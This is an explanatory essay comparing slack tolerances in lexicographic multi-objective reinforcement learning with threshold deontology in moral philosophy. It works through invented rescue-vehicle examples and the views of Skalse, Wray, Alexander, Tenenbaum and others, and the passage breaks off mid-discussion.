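# Slack tolerances in lexicographic reinforcement learning as a model of moderate deontology

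## What are lexicographic learning, tolerance and moderate deontology?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Most agents try to maximise a single score. A lexicographic agent has several objectives ranked by importance, and it pursues a lower one only among the courses of action that do best on the higher one. The name comes from the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. Engineers often relax the ranking with a slack parameter, or tolerance, which lets the agent fall a fixed amount short of the best possible result on the higher objective to gain on the lower one.

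Moderate deontology, a position in moral philosophy, has a similar structure. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they would lead to a better outcome. Moderate deontologists add that the prohibition no longer holds once enough is at stake. The resemblance suggests that a learner with a tolerance might formally model this moral view, or even be a way to build it into a machine.

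### An agent with two objectives

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, which for a vehicle might consist of its position, its speed and the traffic around it. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, which is just a number. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measure the worth of a policy in the standard way, by its expected discounted return:

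J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all possible chance outcomes. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one.

A single reward does not suit every task. Skalse and colleagues give the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, in which not harming people comes before obeying orders, which comes before self-preservation. They argue that there is generally no straightforward way to write one reward function for such a code without sometimes giving the agent an incentive to put a less important objective first. Their agent therefore receives a separate reward signal for each objective, and each policy has one expected return per objective.

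The comparison with ethics needs only two objectives. The primary objective is to minimize V(π), the expected number of violations of a moral constraint under policy π, or the probability of a violation. The secondary objective is to maximize the benefit, B(π). Both V and B are expected returns in the sense just given, with V counting each violation as 1. Strictly, V is an expected number of violations only if γ equals 1, since a lower γ makes later violations count less than earlier ones.

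### Strict order and tolerance

Under a strict lexicographic order, any difference in V, however small, decides between two policies, and B only breaks exact ties. In driving, for example, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rank avoiding collisions first, obeying traffic regulations second, and fuel efficiency or comfort last in *LexiSafe*. They regard any policy that puts comfort ahead of avoiding collisions as unacceptable.

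A strict order uses the secondary objective only to break exact ties. Two ways of driving across a city will hardly ever carry precisely the same risk of a collision, so the secondary objective would almost never affect the choice. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) thought that a strict order can be too rigid for a similar reason, since it rules out accepting a minimal risk even for a large reduction in cost. They therefore added slack to the model. In their example, a car can drive itself only on some roads, and its driver wants both a short trip and little manual driving. If the driver is tired, roads where the car can drive itself come first, with no slack. If the driver is rested, travel time comes first, with some slack, so the car may take a slightly slower route with more self-driving stretches.

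For violations and benefit the idea fits in one line. Let V* be the lowest V that any policy attains, and let δ be the tolerance, a number that is zero or more. The agent should then

maximise B(π) among the policies π for which V(π) ≤ V* + δ.

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, express this condition as V − V* ≤ δ and extend it to longer lists of objectives. Every objective except the last has its own slack, and the best value of each lower objective is the best among policies that meet the conditions above it. Setting δ to zero restores the strict order. Skalse and colleagues define a tolerance for whole policies this way and also a tolerance τ for single acts. The per-act version allows, in each state, every action whose long-run primary value is within τ of the best available there.

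A tolerance is relative to the best attainable result, whereas an absolute level is a fixed score that counts as good enough whatever the best may be. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates slack with a traveller who asks to arrive at most 20 per cent later than the fastest possible trip would allow. Asking to arrive by noon would instead set an absolute level. Some methods called "lexicographic" do not use slack. Yang and colleagues, for instance, first train their agent to minimise expected cost and then let it maximise reward among all policies whose cost stays within a fixed safety budget.

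That second step is a constrained Markov decision process, a sequential problem in which the agent maximises one objective while keeping others within fixed bounds. Miura and colleagues point out that a fixed bound can be too tight for any policy to meet, which leaves the problem without a solution. A tolerance avoids this because the policy that does best on the primary objective always falls within it. The designer also doesn't need to know in advance how much safety the environment allows.

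### Three routes for a rescue vehicle

Suppose a driverless rescue vehicle must choose between the ring road, the main road and a street through a crowded market to reach people stranded by a flood. In the table, which uses invented figures, V is the chance that the vehicle kills a bystander on the way, and B is the expected number of lives it saves by arriving when it does. The last three columns score each route by the weighted sum B − wV, for three values of the weight w.

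| Route | V | B | w = 50 | w = 500 | w = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 0.001 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Main road | 0.003 | 5 | 4.85 | 3.5 | −1 |
| Market street | 0.050 | 9 | 6.5 | −16 | −91 |

Under a strict order the vehicle takes the ring road, because its V of 0.001 is the lowest available. The three additional lives on the main road do not affect the choice, and would not even if the two risks differed by only one in a billion.

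With a tolerance of 0.005, the vehicle accepts any route with a V of at most 0.006, which includes the ring road and the main road but excludes the market street. It takes the main road because that saves more people than the ring road. It makes the same choice at any tolerance from 0.002 up to just under 0.049. Below that range, only the ring road is acceptable. From 0.049 upwards, the market street is acceptable too, and the vehicle takes it because it saves the most people.

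With a weighted sum, the vehicle takes the route with the highest total, without first ruling any out. The weight w is the fixed number of lives saved that offsets one violation. The vehicle takes the market street at a weight of 50, the main road at 500 and the ring road at 2,000, with the choice switching at weights of about 85 and 1,500. So in this one decision, a designer could get any of the three routes by setting either a suitable tolerance or a suitable weight, and the choice of route alone would not reveal which method the vehicle was using.

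This result depends partly on the requirement to commit to one route. Miura and colleagues show that, with a tolerance, a policy that randomises can do better than any policy that doesn't. A vehicle that took the market street in about 6 per cent of such emergencies and the main road in the rest would have an average V of 0.006, exactly at the limit, and would save about 5.26 lives per trip instead of 5.

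### Constraints, absolute and moderate

Deontology's main rival is consequentialism, which in its simplest form holds that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. Deontologists deny this, in part because they believe in constraints. In their essay *Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling use "constraint" to mean a moral restriction that may require a person not to bring about the most good, and that does not stem from a special relationship such as parenthood or a promise. Prohibitions on torture and on killing the innocent are typical. Constraints apply to each person's own conduct. Under an absolute constraint against murder, a person must not commit one murder even if that is the only way to stop someone else from committing two. In a model of this view, V would therefore have to count only the agent's own violations.

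The textbook case for constraints is Transplant, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). A surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save all five. If the act has no other important consequences, simple consequentialism requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient, a verdict nearly everyone finds repugnant.

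Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, pairs the surgeon case with one in which far more is at stake. Nuclear devices are about to kill everyone from Washington to Boston. A man named Janik can stop them only by reaching a detonator that someone has placed inside an innocent bystander, and he cannot retrieve it without killing her. Like the surgeon, Janik would be killing one innocent person to save others, but he would be saving millions.

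Absolutism is the view that some constraints may never be broken, whatever is at stake. An absolutist about killing the innocent forbids both the surgeon and Janik to act. Kant, the best-known absolutist, endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". In a master's thesis on the subject, Cook (2017) says that perhaps the most common and forceful criticism of absolutism is that it allows catastrophes that a single violation would certainly prevent. Some deontologists accept this implication and still defend absolutism.

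Others move to moderate deontology, also known as threshold deontology. On this view the surgeon may not kill but Janik may. Constraints bind even when breaking them would do more good, up to some threshold T, beyond which the consequences determine what is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example that a person may not torture an innocent to save two others but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies between those numbers. T may be the same for every constraint, or it may rise with the gravity of the wrong, so that much less has to be at stake to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Defenders usually set T very high, so in ordinary life a moderate and an absolutist will mostly give the same advice. Philosophers have long disputed where exactly T lies and whether a view with such a threshold is still deontology.

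Johnson follows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in using "infringement" for any act against a constraint and "violation" only for the impermissible ones. In those terms, Janik infringes a constraint without violating it, and Johnson insists that the constraint still applies to him as he does so. The quantity V counts every infringement, including any that a moderate deontologist would allow.

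### Why the two look alike

Absolutism has the form of a strict lexicographic order, at least on the surface. In Rawling's short book *Deontology*, the reason not to kill an innocent person is infinitely strong for the absolutist, while for the moderate it is finite but can still outweigh the greater good that killing would do. A strict order likewise treats the primary objective as infinitely more important, since no amount of B makes up for the smallest increase in V. Such preferences are called "non-Archimedean", meaning that no multiple of the lesser good matches the greater.

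Some researchers have already used such structures from ethics to design agents. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that claims of lexical priority are common in ethical theories and propose that an AI system should give shutdown instructions lexical priority over its other tasks. In the method from *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the agent's mission is to maximise a reward, and ethical and social norms restrict how it may do so.

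Wray and colleagues relaxed a strict ordering of objectives because following it meant giving up large gains to avoid tiny risks. Moderate deontologists relax absolutism for a similar reason: absolutism requires people to accept a catastrophe rather than violate a single constraint. In the simplest version of each approach, a single number sets how far the strict rule is relaxed.

The tolerance δ may not correspond to the threshold T, because they measure different things. The tolerance is an amount of V, the extra risk of a violation that the agent may accept. The threshold is the amount of good that must be at stake before a violation becomes permissible. Janik is also certain to kill, whereas the rescue vehicle only risks killing. It remains to be seen whether the tolerance and the threshold can lead to the same choices despite these differences, or whether the tolerance merely reintroduces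 the ordinary trade-offs that a strict order is meant to prevent.

*Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) treats the tolerance as a hyper-parameter, a setting the designer picks that directly controls how much of the original task's performance the agent may give up for robustness. If the primary objective is not to kill bystanders, someone has to justify setting the tolerance at 0.005 rather than 0.004. Moral philosophers face the same demand when critics ask why the threshold for torture should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred.

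When δ is zero, the formula gives the strict order, which appears to be the counterpart of absolutism. But the rescue vehicle takes the ring road at every tolerance below 0.002, and Skalse and colleagues assume a per-act tolerance above zero in the convergence proof for their value-based learner. A very small tolerance might therefore amount to absolutism in practice, only come close to it, or differ from it in some way that matters.

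## How does a learner apply a tolerance?

In most methods for ranked objectives, the agent discards every action in each state that falls short of the best one on the primary objective by more than the tolerance. It then picks whichever remaining action is best on the secondary objective. Engineers developed this rule in stages, and the early versions had no tolerance.

### From exact ties to slack

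Dynamic programming computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Mitten and Sobel adapted it to ranked objectives under the name ordinal dynamic programming. According to Wray and colleagues, Mitten's 1974 version covered problems with a limited number of steps, and Sobel extended it in 1975 to problems that go on indefinitely.

*Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Its example is a hungry donkey standing between two plates of food. If the donkey walks to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other. The donkey's first priority is to eat enough to stay alive, and its second is to lose as few plates as possible. The paper also counts any amount of food above the survival level as exactly the survival level. This cap makes many policies tie on food,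 so the number of stolen plates can affect the choice.

For each objective, their learner stores a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the long-run return from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. Its filter keeps only the actions whose primary Q-value exactly equals the highest. This works in some tasks because enough actions tie. Gábor and colleagues had a program learn tic-tac-toe with winning (or at least drawing) as the primary objective and finishing quickly as the secondary one. Against opponents that played partly or wholly at random, it won in about 3.3 steps on average, while a learner with only the primary objective took about 4.2. A game has three possible results, so many moves are equally good for the primary objective, but actions rarely carry exactly the same risk of collision.

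### Deleting actions with a known model

Mouaddib had used a strict order for planning problems in 2004. Eleven years later he, Wray and Zilberstein replaced the exact test with slack, in an algorithm they call Lexicographic Value Iteration. It is a planner and not a learner, since someone has to supply the probability of every transition in advance. Ordinary value iteration gives each state a provisional value, then repeatedly replaces that value with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, until the numbers stop changing. With two objectives, the lexicographic version goes as follows:

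1. Run value iteration on the primary objective, with every action available.
2. In each state, delete every action whose primary Q-value is more than η short of the best.
3. Run value iteration on the secondary objective, using only the actions that remain.

With more objectives, the planner repeats the deletion after each one except the last. The slack η is a per-act tolerance, like the τ of Skalse and colleagues. Wray and colleagues derive η from a whole-policy tolerance δ by the formula η = (1 − γ)δ, which keeps the total shortfall over many steps within δ.

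Wray and colleagues also let the designer divide the states into groups and give each group its own priority order. In their driving example, the driver is alert in one group of states and tired in the other. An alert driver becomes tired with a probability of 0.1, so even a plan for an alert driver has to allow for later states where the priorities are reversed. The planner works on one group at a time while holding the other group's values fixed, and alternates until both settle. They prove convergence only under an added assumption, roughly that the values of the group with the largest errors settle first and then don't change again.

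They ran the planner on real road maps of ten American cities, with a slack of ten seconds on the expected travel time. Near Boston Common, the plan sends an alert driver along a direct route and a tired one along a longer route on roads where the car can drive itself. The driver's fatigue, which is a feature of the state, reverses the order here. The size of the possible gain would reverse it only if the designer also wrote that size into the state, for instance by giving a separate order to all states in which more than a thousand people need rescue.

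### One state, four actions

Suppose the rescue vehicle reaches a flooded crossroads with pedestrians nearby. The figures below are invented Q-values, which give the expected numbers of bystanders killed and lives saved from this point on.

| Action | Q-value for V | Q-value for B |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a police escort | 0.0010 | 3.0 |
| Cross at walking pace | 0.0014 | 4.0 |
| Cross at 20 km/h | 0.0019 | 4.1 |
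| Cross at full speed | 0.0200 | 8.0 |

The lowest V is 0.0010, so a per-act tolerance of 0.001 puts the cut-off at 0.0020. Crossing at full speed has a V above the cut-off, so the vehicle rules it out without taking into account the eight lives this would save. The other three actions are within the cut-off. Of these, crossing at 20 km/h saves the most people, so the vehicle does that.

Walking pace would have carried about a quarter less risk and saved almost as many people. The vehicle doesn't choose it because V no longer counts once an action has passed the filter. The vehicle then chooses whichever remaining action saves the most people, even though the difference here is only a tenth of a life, and it would do the same for a thousandth.

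The agent must also apply the filter when it looks ahead, as Gábor and colleagues warn. Suppose that one junction earlier the vehicle could have taken a bypass with the same V, saving five people. The bypass should be compared with the number of lives the vehicle can save at the crossroads given the filter, which is 4.1, the best B among the actions that pass. If the program instead used 8.0, the best B among all four actions, the vehicle would drive to the crossroads, where the filter would rule out the action that saves eight people.

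### Learning the values from experience

Skalse and colleagues built a learner that needs no model. They note that the 1998 algorithm is the special case of theirs in which τ is zero. After each action a in state s, the agent observes the violations v and the benefit b that followed, along with the new state s′, and corrects its estimates. For the two objectives here, one version of their rule becomes

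Q_V(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_V(s, a) + α [ v + γ min Q_V(s′, a′) ]

Q_B(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_B(s, a) + α [ b + γ max Q_B(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the old estimate. The minimum in the upper line runs over all actions a′ in the new state. The maximum in the lower line runs only over the actions that pass the filter in that state, which avoids the mistake at the crossroads. But V is estimated as if the agent will take the safest action at every later step, when it will use its tolerance again at those steps.

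The agent usually chooses an action by applying the filter for each objective in turn and picking at random from the actions that remain. Occasionally it ignores the filter and picks at random from all actions, because it can learn an action's value only by taking it. These random choices become rarer over time, but they include crossing at full speed. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms do not guarantee safety during learning. The tolerance therefore limits the agent only after training.

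The basic version uses one constant τ for every objective. This is awkward when the objectives have different scales, since 0.001 is a large share of the risks in the table but a negligible share of the lives saved. A supplement to the paper therefore replaces the constant with a tolerance function, which may depend on the state, the objective, the time step and all the current Q-values. The function must always be positive and must settle down in the long run. Skalse and colleagues suggest, for example, making the tolerance a fixed proportion of the best Q-value when the designer doesn't know the scale of the rewards, or letting that proportion shrink over time. They also suggest storing the Q-values with few digits, so that the rounding error serves as a tolerance.

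Unlike a constant tolerance, a proportional one grows with the V of the safest action. At a proportion of one half, the vehicle at the crossroads has a tolerance of 0.0005 and crosses at walking pace. In a state where even the safest action has a V of 0.1, its tolerance would be 0.05, a hundred times as large. The agent would therefore be less strict when every option was already dangerous than when it could do almost no harm.

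Under the definition, the function may also depend on the Q-values for benefit, so a designer could make the tolerance on V widen as the number of lives at stake grows. None of the paper's examples does this, but the possibility matters for the comparison with a moral threshold, which is also an amount of good.

In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) proposes another tolerance that varies with the current estimates. The agent learns one Q-value for its task and another for violations of norms such as speed limits. In one example, it has three actions. The first brings no violations and a reward of 10, the second 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15, and the third 1 violation and a reward of 20. Under a strict order, the agent selects the first. A fixed tolerance of 0.3 also admits the second, which the agent then prefers for its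 higher reward.

Alcaraz's alternative sets the tolerance at a percentage of the gap between the best and worst available actions. At 10 per cent, the tolerance in this example is 0.1, and the agent goes back to the action with no violations. Oddly, though, adding a fourth action with ten expected violations changes the agent's choice. The tolerance rises to 1, so the filter discards the new action but admits all the others, and the agent chooses a reward of 20 even though it is certain to commit a violation.

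### Adjusting the whole policy at once

An agent cannot list and filter its actions one by one if they form a continuous range, as steering angles do. Policy-gradient methods avoid the list by adjusting the parameters θ of the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, in small steps that improve its expected return. In the version by Skalse and colleagues, the learner works first on V alone until it reaches some lowest level k. It then tries to

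maximise B(θ) subject to V(θ) ≤ k + τ.

To enforce the limit, it subtracts a penalty and climbs the combined score

B(θ) − λ [ V(θ) − k − τ ].

The multiplier λ grows while V is above the limit and shrinks towards zero while V is below it. If k and τ are both 0.001 and the current policy has a V of 0.003, λ rises with each step until the penalty is large enough to push V back down. In practice the learner works on both objectives at once but moves more slowly on the secondary one, so V has effectively settled before B has much influence.

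Skalse and colleagues keep the symbol τ, but here the tolerance applies to the V of the whole policy, as δ does. They include it for a technical reason. The method of multipliers is reliable if some policy lies strictly inside the limit, but without a tolerance the limit would be the best V, and no policy can do strictly better than that. A small positive tolerance makes room for such a policy, and the learner shrinks it towards zero during training. The learner measures the tolerance from k, the lowest V it has found. This may be lower than the V of similar policies without being the lowest possible, in which case the limit is more than τ above the lowest possible V.

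In *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints*, Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues (2022) wanted a lasting slack, but saw that an ordinary multiplier distorts it because the penalty becomes a bonus whenever the agent uses less than its full slack. At the crossroads, with a slack of 0.001 and a multiplier of 217, crossing at walking pace would score 4.13 and crossing at 20 km/h would score 4.12. The vehicle would choose walking pace because it would still be rewarded for safety inside the slack.

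They fix this by setting the penalty to zero for every action within the slack and penalizing other actions only for the excess. They also calculate how large the multiplier must be to rule out every action beyond the slack. Crossing at full speed exceeds the slack by 0.018 and saves 3.9 more lives than the best permitted action, so the multiplier must be at least 3.9 ÷ 0.018, or about 217. The vehicle then crosses at 20 km/h, as it does with the filter. They tested the method on a navigation task in simulation and on a real robot.

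### A fixed level instead of a margin

Thresholded lexicographic ordering uses an absolute level instead of a tolerance measured from the best result available. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* defines it as clipping every objective except the last at its level before comparing options. For violations, any V below the level counts as equal to the level. Two options that both meet the level tie on V, and B decides between them. If at least one misses it, the agent chooses the option with the lower clipped V.

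The cap on the donkey's food in the 1998 paper is an early case of this rule. Skalse and colleagues describe the paper's algorithm as their own with a tolerance of zero, while *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* treats it as the origin of absolute thresholds. Both descriptions fit because the filter is exact but its input values are capped.

A level of 0.002 and a tolerance of 0.002 lead to the same choice if the rescue vehicle has some route with no risk. Each rule accepts any route with a V of at most 0.002 and takes the one that saves the most people. The rules can choose differently if the flood has driven crowds onto every road. In one such case, the north road has a V of 0.050 and saves two people, and the south road has a V of 0.051 and saves nine. Both exceed the level, so clipping changes neither value, and the level rule selects the north road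 for its slightly lower risk. The tolerance rule accepts any V up to 0.052, so it selects the south road.

When no route meets the level, the level rule becomes a strict order again. An agent following it lets seven more people die to avoid a one-in-a-thousand increase in the chance of killing a bystander. The tolerance rule gives the agent the same leeway in a bad situation as in a good one. If the tolerance and the level are set to the same number, the tolerance is never stricter, even when the safest route meets the level. For example, if that route has a V of 0.0015, the tolerance rule accepts routes up to 0.0035, while the level rule accepts them only up to 0.002.

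Levels are also hard to apply state by state. In a maze from the same paper, the primary objective is to reach a goal and the secondary one is to avoid bad tiles. The agent receives its primary reward only at the goal, and discounting makes that reward worth less the further away the agent is. If the level equals the full reward, only the last step meets it, so the agent ignores the bad tiles everywhere else. Without discounting, every action meets the level because the agent could always go to the goal later, so it has no reason ever to arrive. The paper proposes a policy-gradient method that improves the primary objective up to its level, then pursues the secondary one only in directions that should not undo that progress. In a maze of this kind, four of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded 90 per cent of the time. Li and Czarnecki, working on urban driving, had earlier replaced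 the fixed level with a slack.

### Three jobs for one number

Alcaraz gives two reasons for using a tolerance. The first is that it adds flexibility for people who find a strict order too rigid about norms. The second is that unfinished learning can leave two equivalent actions with slightly different Q-values, such as 0.999 and 0.998, and a strict filter would discard one of them. These reasons call for tolerances of very different sizes. A margin of 0.001 covers the discrepancy in the estimates, but admitting the action with 0.2 expected violations takes a margin two hundred times as large. A designer who chose 0.3 only to guard against noise would unintentionally permit real violations as well.

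In Skalse and colleagues, the tolerance mainly absorbs estimation errors. Suppose two actions carry exactly the same risk, but the learner currently estimates their risks at 0.00100 and 0.00103. With no tolerance, it discards the second action because of sampling error, perhaps along with a large benefit. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it keeps both. The tolerance should shrink as the estimates improve, but no faster, or the learner will make the same mistake again. Their proof that the value-based learner ends up with a strictly lexicographic policy requires a tolerance smaller than any real difference between actions.

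Wray and colleagues use the tolerance to represent a loss that someone is actually willing to accept. The alert driver would accept ten extra seconds of travel time even if the car could predict its arrival to the second.

An absolute level instead sets what counts as good enough. Food beyond the survival level doesn't raise the donkey's primary score, so a policy that yields less of this surplus does just as well on that objective.

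We can tell what a tolerance is for by asking what should happen to it if the agent's estimates became perfect. A tolerance that only absorbs error should then disappear, leaving a strict order. Such a tolerance has no bearing on when a moral constraint can be overridden, and even an absolutist with imperfect estimates would need one. The driver's ten seconds and the donkey's survival level would both stay the same, because they reflect a judgement about what matters, so either could in principle have a moral meaning.

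The meanings would differ, however. With a level of 0.002, any smaller risk to a bystander is no objection to a route, which suits someone who thinks that very small risks wrong nobody. With a tolerance in Wray's sense, the added risk still counts against the route, but the benefit justifies it. That is closer to Johnson's account of Janik, who infringes a constraint that still applies to him.

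## Is the tolerance the same thing as a deontologist's threshold?

The driver who accepts ten extra seconds and Janik, who kills a bystander to save millions, both act against something that normally takes priority, but for different reasons. The driver accepts the delay because it is short. Janik's infringement is about as serious as one can be, and a moderate deontologist allows it only because so many lives depend on it.

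A tolerance limits V regardless of the benefit B, which does not appear in the condition V ≤ V* + δ. Any benefit, however small, can therefore justify extra risk within the limit, but no benefit can justify exceeding it. A stakes threshold instead sets how much good an infringement must do to be justified. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes it as the number of lives at risk at which consequentialist principles override deontological ones, so that killing or torturing an innocent person becomes permissible or even mandatory.

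### Four cases

Suppose the rescue vehicle can either stay parked, with V and B both at zero, or set out. Its tolerance is 0.01, and the stakes threshold is 1,000 lives saved per killing. Since the vehicle often only risks killing someone, the table multiplies the threshold by the probability of a killing. A journey with a 0.5 per cent chance of killing a bystander must therefore save at least five lives. The last column gives the weighted sum B − 1,000V, which is zero for staying parked.

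| Case | V | B | Tolerance of 0.01 | Lives needed (1,000 × V) | Scaled threshold | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.001 | Accept | 5 | Refuse | −4.999 (refuse) |
| 2 | 0.005 | 100 | Accept | 5 | Accept | 95 (accept) |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | Refuse | 1,000 | Refuse | −900 (refuse) |
| 4 | 1 | 1,000,000 | Refuse | 1,000 | Accept | 999,000 (accept) |

In case 1 the vehicle runs a one-in-200 risk of killing a bystander for a one-in-1,000 chance of saving someone. If a thousand vehicles each made one such journey, they would kill about five bystanders and save one person. Each would still set out, because a risk of 0.005 is within the tolerance and saving 0.001 lives is better than saving none. In case 4, which resembles Janik's, the vehicle stays parked and a million people die, because killing one person for certain exceeds the tolerance.

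Choosing a different tolerance doesn't help. Cases 1 and 2 have the same V, so any tolerance that lets the vehicle save a hundred people also lets it take the same risk for almost nothing. Cases 3 and 4 also have the same V, so a tolerance of 1, which Janik would need, would also let the surgeon in Transplant kill his healthy patient. On a graph with V on the horizontal axis and B on the vertical axis, the tolerance is a vertical line at 0.01, and the threshold is a line that slopes up from the origin. Changing the tolerance only moves the vertical line left or right. Only a tolerance that grew with the benefit could match the threshold.

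The scaled threshold and the weighted sum agree in all four cases because B is at least 1,000V exactly when B − 1,000V is at least zero. They can disagree when the agent has several ways to infringe the constraint. Suppose plan A kills one bystander and saves 999,000 people, while plan B kills fifty and saves a million. Both are far past the threshold. Plan A has the higher weighted sum, 998,000 to 950,000. But if consequentialist principles take over past the threshold, as in Alexander's description, a killing counts like any other death, and plan B is better because 951 more people survive.

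### Writing the threshold as a function

The legal scholars Zamir and Medina have tried to state the moral threshold in mathematical terms. In *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), they object that economic analysis of law ignores constraints. Moderate deontology fits common intuitions and legal doctrine better, but it arguably lacks the rigour and precision of economics. They propose to combine the two with threshold functions, which determine whether an act or legal rule that infringes a constraint is permissible. In a reply to critics under the same title, Zamir and Medina (2011) say they have applied the idea to fields including contract law, freedom of speech, the fight against terrorism and legal paternalism.

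The number of lives that must be saved depends on the form of such a function. A simple function could require the lives saved to exceed the lives taken by a fixed margin, or to be at least a fixed multiple of them. With a margin of 999 or a multiple of 1,000, a single killing must save 1,000 people under either form. Ten killings must save 1,009 people under the margin form and 10,000 under the multiple form. The two forms also treat risk differently. In case 2, with an expected 0.005 deaths, the multiple form requires saving five lives, but the margin form still requires saving just over 999, so the vehicle would have to stay parked.

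Only the multiple form is equivalent to a weighted sum. But both forms take the benefit as an input and a fixed tolerance does not, so a fixed tolerance isn't a threshold function of either type.

One may also doubt that a moral threshold should be expressed as a formula. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, points out that with enough ingenuity, someone could find a mathematical function to match almost any set of deontological verdicts. He argues that the more unwieldy the function is, the less likely it is to capture why the acts are wrong. Threshold functions could still be used to organise decisions, but a function that gives the right verdicts may leave out the reasons for them.

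### Does a smaller risk need a smaller benefit?

Alexander describes the threshold in terms of killing and torture, so the table includes an added rule for acts that only risk a killing. Some such rule seems necessary. If every risk of killing required 1,000 lives to justify it, an ambulance could never drive to a single patient. If the constraint covered only killings that were certain, the driver could take any risk short of certainty. Multiplying the threshold by the probability of killing avoids both results.

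Tenenbaum calls this way of handling risk the multiplicative model, and he argues that deontologists have no good reason to adopt it. He agrees that probability matters. In one example, a truck driver carrying food to a famine can save time by crossing farmland where children play, but he could not see them from his cab. He may not cross when the children are on holiday and probably in the fields, but he should cross at harvest time, when a strictly enforced rule keeps them away. Tenenbaum also agrees that a better chance of delivering the food in time can never weaken the case for crossing. But a theory can accept all this without using the multiplicative model.

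He says multiplication makes sense for someone who wants to maximise some value, as an investor wants to maximise returns. A deontologist has no such quantity to maximise, so it is unclear what the product would measure. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, a one-in-ten chance of saying something false may not express a tenth as much disrespect, or any at all.

His other main point is that deontological rules apply to acts, whereas decision theory assigns probabilities to outcomes. What people know affects which acts they can intentionally perform. Suppose a man remembers making his wife a promise but not what it was. The most likely possibility is that he promised to buy yogurt, though even that is not very likely. Under a simple multiplicative rule, he should buy yogurt because that act has the highest expected promise-keeping. Tenenbaum thinks the man must instead find out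 what he promised. If he can't, and this isn't his fault, he no longer has a duty to keep the promise, although he may owe his wife something else.

In the same way, Tenenbaum treats killing someone, endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk as different kinds of act, each with its own rule. An act's kind does not depend only on how likely it is to cause death. A mediocre driver with dreadful aim might be more likely to cause a man's death by driving him home than by firing a few shots at him from ten metres away, but only the shooting endangers him in the morally relevant sense.

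The multiplicative model handles a case about a llama better than Tenenbaum's account does. The llama's owner charges children $20 to pet it and knows that it doesn't spit. He then learns that one girl is so allergic to llama saliva that contact would leave her in agony for life. He should now turn her away, although the llama is no more likely to spit than before. The multiplicative model explains this because the same probability is now multiplied by a much greater harm. Tenenbaum replies that, with so much at stake, the owner may no longer know that the llama won't spit, so letting the girl pet it becomes an act of endangering her. But he concedes that he cannot settle whether knowledge depends on the stakes in this way, and the multiplicative model doesn't need it to.

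He disputes the explanation of why risky acts are wrong, but he accepts that some function might yield the same verdicts as the best deontological theory. An engineer could therefore still use the scaled threshold as an approximation.

The mismatch with the tolerance remains either way. Cases 3 and 4 involve certain killing, so scaling doesn't affect them. For cases 1 and 2, one of Tenenbaum's sample rules forbids endangering a life except to secure a very significant good. A 0.5 per cent chance of killing a bystander presumably endangers that person. Saving a hundred people is a very significant good, but saving a thousandth of a life is not. The rule therefore gives the same verdicts as the scaled threshold without any multiplication, and the vehicle with a tolerance still gives the wrong verdict in cases 1 and 4.

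Tenenbaum's criticism also applies to the tolerance, because he counts a cut-off in confidence as a version of the multiplicative model. He suggests that deontologists may want to say that a tiny difference in risk can't by itself make an impermissible act permissible. Suppose a man wants to shoot his attacker while a bystander is running into the line of fire. Aiming a millimetre to one side would make him very slightly less likely to hit her, but that hardly seems to make the shot permissible. A tolerance of 0.01 likewise separates a risk of 0.0100 from one of 0.0101. The scaled threshold also has a sharp cut-off, between saving 4.99 lives and saving five.

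### What the two have in common

One argument that the tolerance matches the threshold can start from Cook's defence of moderate deontology. The philosopher Saul Smilansky had objected that a view on which constraints and consequences each sometimes override the other is "half-and-half" and should be called pluralism. Cook answers that moderate deontology weights constraints far more heavily. He cites Thomas Nagel, who gives the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of an evil large enough to justify killing one. Cook reads this as a weighting of about 50 to 1 in favour of the constraint. He thinks a view that gave constraints only 70 or 80 per cent of the weight would be hard to call deontology.

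Cook also stresses that moderate deontologists first ask how stringent a constraint is, and only then what consequences could override it. Michael Moore compares the threshold to the top of a dam, which rising water eventually spills over. A dam differs in this respect, because builders choose its height largely to suit the water behind it.

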